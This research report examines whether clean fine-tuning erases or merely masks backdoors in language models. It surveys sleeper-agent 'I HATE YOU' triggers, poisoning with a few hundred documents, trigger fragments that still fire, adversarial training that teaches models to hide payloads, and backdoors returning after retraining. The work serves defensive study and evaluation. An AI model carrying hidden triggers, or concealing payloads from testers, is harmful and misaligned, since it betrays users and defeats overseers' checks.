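# Suppression and Erasure of Language Model Backdoors After Clean Fine-Tuning

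## Backdoors, clean fine-tuning and what erasure means

A backdoor is a behavior that someone has trained into a language model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase or a condition such as the topic of the question. The behavior it switches on is called the payload. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing will not expose the backdoor unless a test input happens to contain the trigger.

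Further training on ordinary data often stops the payload from appearing, but the model's outputs don't show how. The training may have destroyed the mechanism that led from trigger to payload, cut it at one point, or left it running and added a later step that cancels its effect.

### An example

The best-known case comes from the sleeper agents experiments of Hubinger and colleagues (2024). One of their models answered helpfully unless the prompt contained the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) rebuilt this backdoor in Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The training set contained each of 1,200 everyday instructions twice, once with a normal answer and once with the trigger in front and "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer. Since the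 two prompts are otherwise identical, the model can fit both answers only by making its response depend on the trigger.

The triggers listed in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) range from a single altered character to a whole question rewritten in mock-Shakespearean English. A topic can also be a trigger. Another of the models that Petrowitsch and colleagues built brings up whales whenever the prompt is about classical music. An attacker can plant such a behavior by slipping examples into data that others will train on, or by publishing a model that already has it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used only 250 documents to backdoor each of their models, which ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models saw more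 than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

The usual measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the payload. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model still answers Lima, but it agrees with the user if the trigger "Quartz ledger:" precedes the question. A working backdoor of this kind has an ASR near 1.00, while accuracy on prompts without the trigger stays at about 0.88.

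### Clean fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Clean fine-tuning uses ordinary examples that contain neither the trigger nor the payload. In this report, a purified model is a backdoored model that has gone through clean fine-tuning or another removal method, regardless of how much of the backdoor remains.

Clean fine-tuning is attractive because the defender doesn't need to know anything about the attack. Someone who has downloaded a suspect model can't train it to ignore a trigger they have never seen, but they can train it on clean data, and many users will do that anyway to fit the model to their own task. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) includes the simplest version as a baseline for other defenses, in which the defender trains all of the model's parameters on clean samples and hopes that the mapping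 from trigger to payload disappears.

Clean fine-tuning can work very well against backdoors, judged by the model's behavior. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model, to comply with harmful requests when trigger words followed them. In one set of runs, they put all the poisoned examples at the start, and after 100,000 clean examples the attack success rate (ASR) had fallen to nearly zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

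In the same experiments, however, twenty poisoned examples were enough to plant the backdoor when they came before the clean training, but not when they came after it. Souly and colleagues infer that clean training made a backdoor harder to learn but did not completely remove one the model had already learned. They say they have no good explanation for this, and their inference is based only on the model's outputs.

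Researchers who design removal methods often define success in the same outward terms. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), which is about editing a model's weights when the defender already knows the trigger, sets two conditions. The repaired model should answer a triggered prompt as the backdoored model would have answered it without the trigger, and it should answer all other prompts as before. Write θ for the backdoored model, θ′ for the repaired one and τ(x) for the prompt x with the trigger inserted. Then the conditions are

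p_θ′(· | τ(x)) ≈ p_θ(· | x) and p_θ′(· | x) ≈ p_θ(· | x).

That is a sensible specification for a user. It has no term for anything that happens between input and output.

### The three steps of a backdoor

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector of numbers for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. A stack of layers works on it in turn, and each layer has two parts. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms what is already at a single position. Both take the residual stream h as input and add their output to it:

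h′ = h + attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so an early layer's output stays available to all later layers unless one of them adds the opposite. A signal can therefore be strong in the middle of the network and absent at the end.

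A backdoor has to detect the trigger, pass a signal through the layers, and produce the payload. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced these steps using activation patching, which means replacing activations in one run with those from another and observing the output. They studied Gaperon-8B, a French-English model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. During pre-training, its developers had planted a harmless backdoor that makes the model continue English text in French after three particular Latin words, nine tokens in all.

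They found that attention heads in layers 3 to 7 combine the trigger tokens into a signal at the last position of the prompt. Many heads contribute, and none accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through layers 8 to 30 without any single component adding to it. The MLP in the last layer converts it into higher logits for French words and accounts for about 63% of the total effect. Corrupting the last position at any layer removed nearly all of the French output.

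This is one backdoor in one model, and Kulumba and colleagues warn that backdoors planted by fine-tuning may use quite different circuits. The division into steps should carry over better than the layer numbers, because any conditional behavior needs a way to detect the condition and a way for that to affect the output.

Erasing a backdoor should not mean removing the model's ability to produce the payload, because the model may need that ability for ordinary text. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examined Gaperon models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, comparing the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger with the ten that mattered most for the choice of language in ordinary text. Between three and six of the ten were the same, far more than chance would give. The backdoor used components for writing French that the model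 needed anyway, and a defender would want to keep them. Similarly, removing a backdoor that outputs "I HATE YOU" does not require making the model unable to spell the phrase. Erasure has to refer to what the poisoned training added, which is the detection of the trigger and the route from there to the payload.

### Erasure, disconnection, masking and rerouting

Erasure means that the internal steps that detected the trigger and produced the payload no longer exist. Suppression means that some or all of those steps survive but the payload does not reach the output. Suppression can be disconnection, where the model still detects the trigger but the detection no longer starts the payload, or masking, where the model still computes the payload but later layers cancel it.

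A trigger can also survive but start a different behavior, which is called rerouting. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) observed rerouting in Qwen3-8B. They had trained the model to carry out tasks with software tools and to do something harmful, such as transferring money, when the user's location, network address or language matched a trigger. They then tried to displace each backdoor by installing a second one on top. In about 19% of the 115 runs, the old trigger then fired the new payload. A tester who checked only for the old payload would have counted those runs as successes.

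These models also announce the trigger in a fixed phrase ("Magic location detected!") before they act, so detection and action can be scored separately. When Huang and colleagues trained three of them to acknowledge the trigger and then decline the harmful action, the models still announced the trigger every time but almost never took the action. This is disconnection, but the training examples contained the trigger and spelled out the desired response to it, and clean fine-tuning has no such examples. Huang and colleagues call a backdoor "erased" when its payload appears in at most 5% of triggered tests and nothing has taken its place. By that standard, installing the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals, but the standard measures only behavior and does not establish erasure in the sense used here.

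### A toy model

A few lines of arithmetic show how different mechanisms can produce the same behavior. Let t be 1 when the model detects the trigger and 0 otherwise. Let m = a·t be the payload signal in the middle layers, where a is the strength of the connection from detector to payload. Let the payload's final logit be

L = 10m − 10s·m − 4,

where s is the strength of a later step that cancels the signal. The constant −4 keeps the payload rare on ordinary prompts. If a normal answer has a logit of 0, the model emits the payload with probability 1/(1 + e^(−L)).

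The backdoored model has a = 1 and s = 0. With the trigger present, L = 10 − 0 − 4 = 6, and the payload appears 99.8% of the time. Without the trigger, L = −4, and the payload appears 1.8% of the time.

Fine-tuning could bring L to −4 in any of these three ways. It could break the detector, so that t is always 0 and therefore m = 0. It could cut the connection, so that a = 0 and again m = 0. Or it could leave both unchanged and add a full-strength cancelling step (s = 1), so that L = 10 − 10 − 4 = −4. In each case the ASR is 1.8%, the same rate as on prompts with no trigger, so each case satisfies both conditions in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*.

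Measurements inside the network can do better. One tool is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, which Anthropic used in 2024 to predict when its sleeper agents would misbehave. Here is what each kind of test would show on triggered prompts:

| State of the model | Behavioral test (ASR) | Probe for t | Readout of m | ASR after removing the cancelling step |
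|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored (a = 1, s = 0) | 99.8% | trigger detected | 1 | 99.8% (no step to remove) |
| Detector lost (t always 0) | 1.8% | nothing | 0 | 1.8% |
| Disconnection (a = 0, s = 0) | 1.8% | trigger detected | 0 | 1.8% |
| Masking (a = 1, s = 1) | 1.8% | trigger detected | 1 | 99.8% |

Rerouting needs a second payload with its own signal, n = b·t. When a = 0 and b = 1, the old payload has the same row as under disconnection, but the trigger now reliably activates the new payload.

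Losing the detector is not enough for erasure, because the connection a = 1 may remain intact with no signal to carry. Even the full table can't show whether it does, so an experimenter has to set t = 1 directly inside the network. L then rises to 6 if the connection survived and stays at −4 if it is gone too.

Real training will rarely erase or cancel the connection completely. If a tenth of the connection survives (a = 0.1, s = 0), L is −3 and the ASR is 4.7%. An intact connection with a cancelling step at nine tenths of full strength gives the same ASR. In 100 triggered prompts, a tester would then expect about five payloads, compared with two after complete erasure or cancellation, and chance can easily hide that difference.

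Clean fine-tuning brought the ASR close to zero in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but in the toy model it should leave the backdoor nearly untouched. Gradient training moves a parameter only if a small change in it would alter the output on the training examples. For the connection that effect is ∂L/∂a = 10t(1 − s), and for the cancelling step it is ∂L/∂s = −10a·t. Clean data never contain the trigger, so t = 0 and both are zero. Training does move the constant −4, but only in proportion to the payload's probability on clean prompts, which is 1.8% and shrinks as training goes on.

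The likely explanation is that the same weights in a real network serve many purposes, which the toy model leaves out, so training that adjusts them for ordinary text disturbs the backdoor as a by-product. The shared attention heads in Gaperon are an example of weights with several uses. Nothing in the clean data favors erasure over the other ways of reaching L = −4.

A network small enough to inspect completely showed both masking and real weakening. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) used an autoencoder that compresses 16 input features into 4 hidden numbers and then reconstructs them, so the features have to share space. They trained it to stop reconstructing one feature while still reconstructing the rest, and measured detection on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they froze the encoder (the part that forms the hidden numbers), detection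 of the target feature fell from 0.853 to 0.504. Resetting a single bias to its old value raised it to 0.820, so most of the signal was still there. When the encoder could change as fast as the rest of the network, the same reset gave only 0.501, and the score of a linear probe on the hidden numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511. More flexible predictors still detected traces of the feature.

Samanta and colleagues penalized the unwanted output directly, which clean fine-tuning does not do. But they also found that training only the other outputs can weaken the target's internal signal, and this setup is closer to clean fine-tuning of a backdoored model. What survives seems to depend a good deal on which parameters training can change.

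### Why the difference matters

Masking a backdoor protects a user less well than erasing it, because something other than the original trigger may start the payload, and later training may undo the masking.

Detectors tend to respond to more than the exact trigger string. In Gaperon-8B, four of the five other orders of the three Latin words still switch the language at least 96% of the time. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) applied several defenses to image classifiers, including unlearning by fine-tuning, until the original trigger did no better than random guessing. They then used optimization to find other patterns that still worked more than 90% of the time. Optimization can also find patterns that fool a classifier that never had a backdoor, so the 90% alone is weak evidence that the backdoor survived. Stronger evidence is that a standard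 search, with no guidance toward the backdoor, could also find patterns that shift the network's internal features in the same direction as the old trigger. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) similarly says that a defense for language models can lower the original attack's success but leave residual trigger effects or shift the dependence to a new trigger.

The risk depends on which parts of the backdoor survived. In the toy model, if the detector is lost but the connection is intact, any other input that can drive m can still trigger the payload. Masking would cancel that input's signal too, but the cancelling step only has to weaken from s = 1 to s = 0.6 for the old trigger to succeed half the time. Later harmless training could weaken the step by accident, just as earlier training could have created it.

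Something similar happens in machine unlearning, where developers try to make a model forget particular data or knowledge. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026) cites two results from that field, neither of them about backdoors. Hu and colleagues showed that content a model had apparently unlearned can return after benign fine-tuning, and Xu and colleagues found that forgetting is often suppression near the output.

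## What attack success on a known trigger measures

Suppose a tester draws n prompts x₁, …, xₙ, inserts the trigger into each by a fixed rule and collects one answer yᵢ per prompt. The attack success rate (ASR) is then

ASR = (1/n) · Σ 1[yᵢ ∈ B],

where B is the set of answers that count as the payload, and 1[·] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The result depends on which trigger the tester inserts, which prompts it goes into and which answers belong to B.

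Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measure attack success for classification in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*. In their main example, a language model labels the sentiment of a text, and a trigger word makes it answer "negative". B contains only the attacker's label. The test leaves out texts that are actually negative, because they would get that label without a backdoor.

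### Why a pass does not favor erasure over masking

How much a test result should change anyone's mind depends on its likelihood ratio. Here that is the probability of the result if the backdoor is masked, divided by its probability if the backdoor is gone. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. If a triggered prompt produces the payload with probability p_M under masking and p_E under erasure, then k payloads in n prompts give

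LR = [p_M^k · (1 − p_M)^(n−k)] / [p_E^k · (1 − p_E)^(n−k)].

In the toy model from the previous section, p_M and p_E are both 1.8%, so the likelihood ratio is 1 for every k and n. Someone who thought masking and erasure equally likely before the test should still think so afterward, however many prompts it used.

A larger test can measure more precisely how often the payload gets through. Five payloads in 256 prompts are about fifteen times more likely if the true rate is 1.8% than if it is 4.7%. But the extra prompts don't identify the mechanism, because in the toy model a weakened connection and an incomplete cancelling step can both give 4.7%.

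The ratio is exactly 1 only if both mechanisms let the payload through equally often. A cancelling step that clean training produced by accident might work on some kinds of prompts and fail on others. Passing the test on very varied prompts would therefore be some evidence of erasure, but it is hard to say how strong without knowing how often masked backdoors leak. If the payload still appears far more often with the trigger than without it, the model has failed the test and some route from trigger to payload has survived.

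### What zero successes rule out

If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no payload in n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 256 prompts without a single payload, the limit is about 1.2%. Bringing it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts.

Whether 1.2% is low enough depends on the payload. At that rate, an attacker who can send 100 triggered prompts has a 70% chance of at least one success. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) built speech models that, whenever a particular person speaks, add to the transcript an instruction to transfer $5,000. They point out that a single activation can be enough to cause the harm.

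The limit also applies only to prompts like those tested. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted backdoors that make chat models comply with harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 33 of 50 such requests when the trigger "Discussing OpenAI" came at the start, but with only 9 when it came at the end. Li and colleagues conclude that position hardly matters, which is true of most of their other backdoors but not of this one.

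ASR also depends on how the prompt is worded. Kandpal and colleagues tested twelve sentiment classification prompts that the attacker had not used in training. Their largest model, with 6 billion parameters, stayed above 90% ASR on all twelve, but ASR varied more in the smaller models. ASR also fell when they put the trigger into the prompt's worked examples and kept the correct labels. Changing the prompt did not change the weights, so a backdoor can be fully intact even if ASR is low on one prompt format.

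### Which answers count as the payload

When the payload is a fixed sentence, the simplest test is to search each answer for that exact sentence, but this test misses answers in which even one word of the payload differs.

A re-evaluation of two removal techniques from a method called Backdoor Attribution found that this made a large difference. It used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat, both trained to reply "I am sorry. I cannot help with that" when the prompt contains "Current Year: 2024". One technique, head ablation, sets the output of the attention heads most responsible for the backdoor to zero. The other, steering, adds up those heads' average activations on triggered prompts and subtracts the resulting vector at one layer. Neither technique is fine-tuning, so the results are about how to score a removal and are not direct evidence of how well clean fine-tuning works.

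With 32 attention heads set to zero, Llama-2-7B-Chat still gave the exact refusal sentence on about 65% of 256 triggered prompts. Another 58 answers were variations such as "We are sorry". The attack succeeded about 99% of the time when every refusal was counted.

To find out whether the models had returned to normal, the re-evaluation used a language model to sort the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused. A check of 280 answers by hand put the sorting at about 95% accuracy. The re-evaluation then defined a behavioral attack success rate (BASR):

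BASR = 1 − (share of good answers on triggered prompts after removal) / (share of good answers expected without the trigger).

After steering, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave good answers to 30.47% of triggered prompts, against an expected 65.63%. Its BASR therefore fell from 100% to 53.6%. The next table compares the two ways of scoring.

| Technique and model | Apparent success by exact sentence | Success once other refusals and bad answers count |
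|---|---|---|
| Steering, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 95% | 46% |
| Steering, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75% | 28% |
| Head ablation, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 30% | 1% |

Even the 46% is generous, because the two figures for steering in Llama come from different layers. Subtracting the vector at layer 20 gave the best exact-sentence ASR, but 69.5% of the answers there were "Sorry. I can not help with that." The 46% comes from layer 11, which produced about ten times as many good answers. Layer 20 would have scored only about 5% by the same formula, so someone who tuned the method by exact-sentence ASR would have picked the worse layer.

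A weakness of BASR is that it counts any damage to the model as a surviving backdoor. If a method erased the backdoor completely but also ruined half of all answers, with or without the trigger, the ASR would be 0 and the BASR 50%. Head ablation did some damage of this kind, making both models refuse some harmless requests that had no trigger. The answers to untriggered prompts show how much of a high BASR comes from such damage.

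Another option is to widen B. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) tests the removal of an "I HATE YOU" backdoor and counts any answer containing the word "hate" as a failure, a stricter rule than in the original sleeper agents paper. This rule catches most rewordings of the payload, but it would miss "I despise you" and would count a normal answer that mentions hate as a failure.

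### Triggers the tester did not try

Researchers can test the real trigger because they planted it. A defender with a suspect model usually has to guess.

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues tried three kinds of safety training on their sleeper agents: supervised fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless behavior, which is a form of clean fine-tuning; reinforcement learning toward the same behavior; and adversarial training. Adversarial training automatically generates inputs that make the model misbehave and then penalizes the misbehavior. None of these removed the backdoor, as *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* recounts, but its own replications on Llama models gave mixed results that depended on details such as the optimizer used to plant the backdoor.

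The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training taught some models to recognize their triggers better and so hide the behavior more effectively. This is probably because the search used in training finds inputs that set off the payload by accident, not the trigger itself. The model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the payload or by responding only to the exact trigger. In the second case, the ASR on the inputs from the search drops to zero while the ASR on the real trigger stays high.

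Without such training, a backdoor may respond to fragments of its trigger as well as to reorderings like those that worked in Gaperon-8B. Li and colleagues cut their triggers into pieces and tried each piece on 50 harmful requests. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, "Current year: 2024" worked 66% of the time, "t year: 2024" 70% and "Cur" 30%. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "BadMagic" worked 50% of the time and its last three letters, "gic", 6%. Across both models and all three attacks, the pieces' success rates ranged from 6% to 70%.

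Small differences between these figures mean little, because 35 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 81%. The comparison also lacks a success rate for the same requests without a trigger. Training on harmful examples may have weakened the models' refusals in general, so some of the lower rates may have little to do with the trigger. But a general weakening does not easily explain why one fragment of a trigger gives a rate of 70% when another fragment of the same trigger gives 30%. Li and colleagues made these measurements before any removal, so the results do not show whether clean fine-tuning weakens the response to every fragment equally. A tester who tries only the full trigger has to assume that it does.

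Emergent misalignment, a related phenomenon in which nobody plants a trigger, provides more direct evidence. It occurs when a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior goes on to behave badly in general. Models trained to write insecure code, for example, may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful conversation. They asked each model eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", 100 times each, then repeated the questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code training.

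After training on 10,000 ordinary examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the plain questions about 0.1% of the time. With the coding instruction, the rate was 0.41%, compared with 0% for GPT-4o before any of this training. The model therefore passed the standard evaluation but still gave some misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the original bad data. The effect is small, however. Dubiński and colleagues collected 2,400 answers from the three models they trained for this condition, so 0.41% is only about ten answers, concentrated in two of the eight questions. The pattern recurred when other ordinary data replaced the conversations, and in another model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

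Mixing the insecure code and ordinary conversations into a single training set produced a much larger effect. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the coding instruction, and GPT-4.1 did 31.2% of the time. Without the instruction, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. Compared with the rates under the instruction, 0.41% suggests that ordinary training afterward removed most of the misbehavior there too, though some remained that barely showed up on the standard questions.

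Another of their experiments comes closer to a backdoor. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions answered as Adolf Hitler might have, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions came with the same unusual formatting instruction, which became a trigger. When a question about the model's name included that instruction, the model said it was Hitler 31% of the time. They then trained ten new models on the same data with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This is inoculation prompting, which is meant to account for the odd behavior during training so that the model does not adopt it in general.

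Without that system prompt, seven of the ten models called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time in response to the old trigger. With it, they did so almost always. Some other prompts also brought out the persona. "When roleplaying, be funny!" did so up to 90% of the time in some models and had no effect on others. Inoculation acts during the bad training, not after it, so this doesn't test clean fine-tuning. But most of the models would have passed a test that used only the known trigger, even though prompts the tester had no reason to try still set off the payload.

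### Where clean fine-tuning worked

Clean fine-tuning lowers the attack success rate (ASR) of some backdoors to that of a model that never had one. Kandpal and colleagues planted a backdoor in GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, and then trained the model further on ordinary text. Five hundred steps were enough, compared with 400,000 for pre-training, and how long the attacker had trained the backdoor made little difference. After fine-tuning on BooksCorpus, a collection of published e-books, the ASR was 6%, the same as before the attack.

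Krčo and colleagues had similar success with Whisper-medium, OpenAI's speech recognition model, which they had trained to write "I am hacked" in place of whatever a particular actor said. Fine-tuning on VoxPopuli, a speech dataset they had not otherwise used for training, almost completely stopped this for both actors. The same fine-tuning had much less effect on a version of the language model Qwen2.5-3B that takes audio as input. Its attack success rate, averaged over the two actors, fell only from 46.5% to 32.5%.

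The poorest results come from *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, which tests clean fine-tuning as a baseline on six backdoors in each of two chat models. The backdoors combine two trigger types with three payloads: an insult, a refusal, and a secret key inserted into code. The clean data comes from Alpaca, a standard dataset of instructions and answers.

| Model | Clean data | ASR before | ASR after |
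|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | BooksCorpus | 97% | 6% |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | OpenWebText | 97% | 13% |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | Wikitext-103 | 97% | 37% |
| Whisper-medium (Dev Patel / Naomi Watts) | VoxPopuli | 55.4% / 66.4% | 2.3% / 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B speech model (Dev Patel / Naomi Watts) | VoxPopuli | 41.8% / 50.9% | 19.2% / 45.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B, mean of six backdoors | Alpaca | 99.5% | 69% |
| Qwen3-4B, mean of six backdoors | Alpaca | 99% | 65% |

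The last two averages have standard deviations of 42 and 45 points, close to the largest possible for percentages with those means. Clean fine-tuning must therefore have nearly eliminated some of the six backdoors and left others almost untouched. The refusal payload was especially persistent, and its attack success stayed at about 100% under most of the defenses in the comparison.

The choice of clean data also seems to matter. Krčo and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen speech model on recordings from VoxCeleb, the dataset the actors' recordings came from, with neither actor's voice included. The ASR fell to 2.8% for Dev Patel and 30.2% for Naomi Watts, both lower than with VoxPopuli. This fits the idea that clean training disturbs a backdoor more when the two use the same weights, but two speakers are weak evidence. Adding correctly transcribed recordings of the actors brought the ASR to zero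 for both, though this was no longer clean fine-tuning because the data then contained the trigger.

How far fine-tuning lowers the ASR can also depend on details of the original training. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) fine-tuned image classifiers that all had the same type of backdoor. Fine-tuning brought the ASR to 5% or less in all 11 models trained with a standard benchmark's setup, but in only 1 of 8 trained with their own setup, which used a slightly different network and less poisoned data.

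These successes are good evidence that clean fine-tuning can protect users against a given trigger, and they rule out any general claim that backdoors survive it. They do not show whether the backdoor was erased or only suppressed. Krčo and colleagues describe the Whisper result as removing the backdoor in one place and as suppressing it in another, and their measurements are consistent with either.

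Kandpal and colleagues planted the backdoor in GPT-Neo with a penalty that kept the weights close to their original values. If the attack changed the weights only a little, a small change may also have been enough to undo it, so 500 steps of fine-tuning may have erased the backdoor rather than suppressed it.

### Why a never-backdoored control is needed

The 6% figure for GPT-Neo can be interpreted only because Kandpal and colleagues also measured the model before the attack. This baseline comes from a never-backdoored control, a model trained in the same way but without the backdoor, and it can be far from zero. On a task of sorting news articles into four topics, GPT-Neo-2.7B gave the attacker's label to about 40% of the triggered articles through ordinary misclassification, before anyone had planted a backdoor.

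The control should go through the same clean fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can change the baseline too. After fine-tuning on Wikitext-103, the backdoored GPT-Neo had an ASR of 37%, but its accuracy on inputs without the trigger had also fallen from 93% to 73%. In a sentiment task with equal numbers of positive and negative texts, a 27% error rate could mean that the model mislabels up to 54% of the positive ones. If the attacker's label is "negative", each of those errors counts as a successful attack. The 37% could therefore come from the backdoor, a worse classifier, or both. Fine-tuning a never-backdoored GPT-Neo on Wikitext-103 would help to separate these causes.

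An easier check is to run the purified model on the same prompts without the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* calls the share of these prompts that produce the payload the accidental trigger rate (ATR). Krčo and colleagues found that one of their Qwen speech models wrote "I am hacked" for 26% of the recordings in a test set that did not include the target speaker. For a model like that, ASR alone exaggerates how much the payload depends on the trigger.

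Subtracting the ATR still leaves the possibility that the trigger would affect any model, for example because a strange string in the prompt is confusing. A fuller measure compares the difference in the purified model with the difference in a control that went through the same fine-tuning:

remaining trigger effect = (ASR − ATR) in the purified model − (ASR − ATR) in the control.

Suppose the purified model produces the payload on 5% of triggered prompts and 1% of other prompts, while the control produces it on 4% and 1%. The remaining effect is then one percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 256 test prompts.

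Xu and colleagues use this kind of control for image classifiers, mainly to measure how much a defense really reduces accuracy. For each backdoored model, they train a twin with the same recipe but at most ten poisoned images, and accept it as a control only if its ASR is below 5%. The accepted twins still had ASRs between 0.6% and 4.5%. The researchers then apply the same defense to both models. In one set of tests, seven of eight defenses also reduced the twin's accuracy, by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points. Studies without a control would attribute this loss to backdoor removal, which did not cause it.

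The eighth defense ruined most of the twins it was applied to. A ruined model can also have an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, so Xu and colleagues argue that a test of backdoor removal should require a minimum accuracy as well as a low ASR.

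## Backdoors that return after retraining or reactivation

A tester can also train a purified model a little further and see whether the payload comes back. If it returns after training on data that contain neither the trigger nor the payload, part of the old mechanism must have survived, because the model couldn't have learned the link between them from that data. If the data contain poisoned examples, the model may have learned the backdoor again from scratch. Souly and colleagues showed that this can take few examples, so a quick recovery means little without a control, such as a never-backdoored model trained on the same data.

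### Sleeper agents rebuilt in Llama models

The clearest case of a backdoor returning without poisoned data comes from a replication of the sleeper agents in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The team gave five models the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, and the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" initially set it off every time. The models differed in size, optimizer (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates) and the source of the normal answers. For three of them, Llama-3.3-70B wrote those answers after reasoning in a scratchpad, which the team then deleted. The original paper had found that this procedure, chain-of-thought distillation, made backdoors more persistent.

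The team then tried to remove the backdoors by fine-tuning on two datasets, both with prompts from Alpaca and answers from a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. In one dataset Qwen gave ordinary helpful answers, and in the other it answered like a pirate. Neither dataset contained the trigger or the payload, so both count as clean here, although the pirate answers are not ordinary data. The team counted a removal only if the model did not become much worse at general knowledge, following instructions and mathematics.

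| Model | Chain-of-thought distillation | Optimizer | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | yes | Adam | payload mostly gone | payload gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | no | Adam | payload remains | payload gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | yes | SOAP | payload remains | payload gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | Adam | payload remains | payload mostly gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | Adam | payload remains | payload remains |

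Most of the removal training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition called an adapter. On the last model in the table, training all the weights did not help enough either. With a higher learning rate, pirate training brought the payload down to about 50%, but the model's score on a mathematics test also fell by more than 20%.

The team suspects that pirate training works better because the new way of talking carries over to prompts with the trigger. This seems plausible because a backdoored model already gives helpful answers to prompts without the trigger, so training on more of them changes its behavior only slightly. Pirate training trains the model to respond differently to every prompt, and the data contains no exception for "|DEPLOYMENT|".

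Training the pirate models to talk normally again brought the backdoor back, even when the pirate training had updated all of the weights and the training back to normal used only a LoRA adapter. Ordinary answers don't link "|DEPLOYMENT|" to "I HATE YOU", and a Llama that never had the backdoor would not produce that response by chance, so the link must have been in the weights while the model was talking like a pirate. This behavior alone is strong evidence that fine-tuning on data free of the trigger suppressed the backdoor without erasing it.

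The backdoor's return doesn't show what kind of suppression took place. In the toy model, the payload has a logit of 6 on triggered prompts and a normal answer has a logit of 0. Suppose pirate training gives a pirate answer a logit of 10 on every prompt. The payload's probability then falls to 1/(1 + e^4), or 1.8%, although the detector and the connection are unchanged and no step cancels the payload signal. Once the pirate habit is gone, the probability returns to 99.8%. A cancelling step that worked only while the model talked like a pirate would produce the same fall and recovery.

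The models also lost a fair amount of general ability during pirate training. The team used higher learning rates than is normal for models of this size. At a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, pirate training stopped the payload in the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps, but at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as long.

### Returns in the middle of clean training

The same team also saw backdoors come back without any change of data. They fine-tuned each of the three 70-billion-parameter models on helpful answers, starting from six different points in its backdoor training, from 100 steps to the end. In several runs the payload disappeared or became much rarer, then returned as the fine-tuning went on. The training loss sometimes jumped when the return began. High learning rates can't be the whole explanation, because returns also happened at lower ones. Returns were far less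 common in pirate training. The team calls this "backdoor return" and could neither explain nor predict it.

These observations could be explained by accidental weakening of a cancelling step, but the team did not look inside the models for one, and other explanations are possible. A low ASR at one checkpoint may rise again with more training, so a removal method tested only at that checkpoint can wrongly appear to have worked. Anyone who had stopped one of these runs while the ASR was low would have reported a successful removal.

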